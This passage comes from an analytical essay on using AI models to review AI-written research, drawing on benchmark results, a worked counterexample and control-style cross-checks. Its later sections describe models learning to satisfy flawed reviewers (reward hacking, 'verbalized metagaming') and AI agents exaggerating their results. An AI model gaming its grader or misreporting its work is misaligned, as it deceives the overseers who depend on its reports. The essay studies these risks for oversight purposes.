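Even the 60% is weak evidence of ability. It corresponds to about 55 correct choices out of 92, and a model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If twenty models guessed independently, the chance that at least one reached this score would be slightly better than even. Some proposals also appear in several pairs, so the 92 choices provide less evidence than 92 independent ones would. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty in each model's score at roughly ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models with much confidence.

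The results suggest that a model that is good at other tasks is not necessarily good at judging research. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents when Baig and colleagues evaluated them.

Fable 5 agreed with the experts more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If these pairs are part of the 92 and the model judged them all in the same way, it agreed with the experts on only about four of the other 18, which is fewer than guessing would usually give. Baig and colleagues found some evidence for a possible explanation, which is that models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both address the same one. An expert may prefer a proposal that answers a slightly different question but is more likely to produce something useful.

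The comparison with people is also less fair than it appears from the headline figures. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not. One of the authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. The author had not let the models debate, on the view that a reasoning model should be able to use extra time more efficiently by thinking than by imitating a discussion. Fable 5 improved with more thinking time, but other models did not. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

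These objections weaken the claim that people have better judgement than models, but they don't make the models' scores more useful to an overseer. Someone who used Fable 5 to choose between proposals would disagree with the experts on about two pairs in five, even when the experts felt confident. Before discussion, the experts agreed with each other at a rate close to chance, so one expert's quick opinion may not be much better. A funder who wants a reliable choice should probably pay for experts to discuss the proposals.

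### Shared blind spots

AI reviewers will increasingly judge work that AI wrote. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model also preferred its own output to better human work, a company that let the model choose between its own report and an employee's could discard the better one.

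A model could have such a preference because it may judge quality in much the same way when it writes and when it reviews. TASTE cannot test for this directly, because Claude wrote both proposals in every pair. The preference may still have affected the scores, since the models had to find differences in quality between texts that another model had written to its own standards.

The problem is worse for errors than for style, because an author that checks its own work removes the errors it can recognise. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a set of proofs, then recognises and corrects 80 of them. A second copy of the model would find none of the remaining 20, even though it might find 80% of the errors in proofs by other authors. A different model that also recognises 80% of errors, but has unrelated blind spots, would find 16 of the 20.

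Tests on human mistakes may therefore greatly overstate how well a model reviews AI-written work. People wrote the SNARG paper, and the AI reviewer noticed a problem they had overlooked. This is little evidence that the same model would have noticed the problem if it had written the construction itself.

zkSecurity has noticed in its own testing that reviews seem to work better when a different agent carries them out, or when different models review each other's work. It says that it doesn't know why this happens, or whether the effect is real. The numbers above suggest that a change of model should help more than a new set of instructions for the same model, but two models trained on similar data may still miss many of the same errors, as models from competing companies did in Vidoc's security tests.

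### Training a model to satisfy its reviewer

The previous argument assumes that the author is trying to be right, but training can change that. In a common method, a model produces many answers, a reviewer scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reviewer sometimes accepts wrong answers, training makes those more likely too.

The effect depends heavily on how difficult the task is. Consider a reviewer that accepts every correct proof and only 5% of incorrect ones, and a model that attempts 1,000 proofs at each of two levels of difficulty:

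| | Easier problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs, all accepted | 500 | 20 |
| Incorrect proofs | 500 | 980 |
| Incorrect proofs accepted | 25 | 49 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are incorrect | 5% | 71% |

On the easier problems, nearly all the rewarded proofs are correct, so training mostly improves the model's ability to prove things. But most of the rewarded proofs on the hard problems are incorrect proofs that the reviewer accepted, and training makes the model write more of them. The reviewer's 5% error rate is then no longer a reliable estimate, because it was measured on proofs written before the model had learned which errors the reviewer misses.

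Mechanical checkers also have this weakness when they contain bugs, as the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs showed. Developers can fix a bug, but if a language model tends to accept confident, well-organised arguments, they have no single line of code to repair.

Models sometimes consider how a reviewer will grade or reward them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "verbalized metagaming" when it appears in a model's written reasoning. Such reasoning does not establish that the model gave a misleading answer. OpenAI also warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

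In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't show that training against a reviewer caused the behaviour.

When a model is trained on an AI reviewer's scores, developers can have a second reviewer score the same work without using those scores in training. If the first reviewer's scores rise while the second's stay flat, the model has probably learned to exploit the first. This test fails if both reviewers miss the same errors, so people still need to read some of the highest-scoring work.

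### Objections that people can test

An overseer doesn't have to trust a reviewer whose objections can be tested. The best objection is a counterexample, because anyone can check it without knowing how the reviewer found it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* includes a counterexample in a chapter by Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni, who gave a model a research paper and asked it to solve one of its open questions.

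In the paper's problem, items arrive one at a time in random order, and each goes permanently to one of several agents. The greedy rule gives each item to the agent whose total value it increases most. The paper's conjecture was that adding copies of items at the end brings, on average, no more gain than moving the original items to the end. If true, this would have raised the proved minimum for the greedy rule from about 50.5% of the best possible total to 56.7%.

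The model answered with two agents and three items, here called A, B and C. These are the agents' values for each combination of items:

| | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| Second agent | 10 | 7 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |

If the items arrive in the order A, B, C, the first agent receives A, because A adds 10.1 for the first agent and 10 for the second. B then goes to the second agent, for whom it adds 7 rather than 5.1. C goes to the first, for whom it adds 10.1 rather than 9. An agent gains nothing from a copy of an item it already has, so a copy of A would add 10 for the second agent, a copy of B would add 5.1 for the first, and a copy of C would add 9 for the second, a total of 24.1. When the original items move to the end instead, A adds 5.1, B adds 5.1 and C adds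 10.1, a total of 20.3.

The same calculation for all six orders gives:

| Order of arrival | Total gain from copies | Total gain from moves |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24.1 | 20.3 |
| B, A, C | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| Each of the other four | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| Average | 20.43 | 20.3 |

The average for copies is higher, so the conjecture is false. The researchers checked the arithmetic themselves, which takes a few minutes, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model was reliable or had been trained to please a reviewer.

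A reviewer's objection to an experiment can also be tested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited how much text the tested models could produce. The limit was so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who suspected that the limit was the cause could propose a rerun with a higher one, which would settle the question. An overall rating of the experiment, even an accurate one, would not give the overseer a test to run.

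Testing work by running it can also correct an author's exaggerated account of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique comparable to one in a recent human paper. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". The researchers could measure the improvement directly, so they didn't have to rely on the agents' claims or on another model's opinion of them.

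People still have to exercise some judgement after a successful test. The counterexample refuted the conjecture but left open whether the greedy rule achieves 56.7%, which it might do for some other reason. With the SNARG paper, a reader could easily confirm that the construction was weaker than the definition, but had to know the security proof to see that the difference was fatal, because a small probability of failure might have been harmless in another paper.

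Testing a reviewer's objections also doesn't reveal the errors it doesn't mention. If an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, the overseer still needs to know how often it accepts flawed work by the same kind of author. A team can estimate this by planting known errors in AI-written proofs and counting how many the reviewer misses, though planted errors may be easier to spot than those an AI author makes without noticing.
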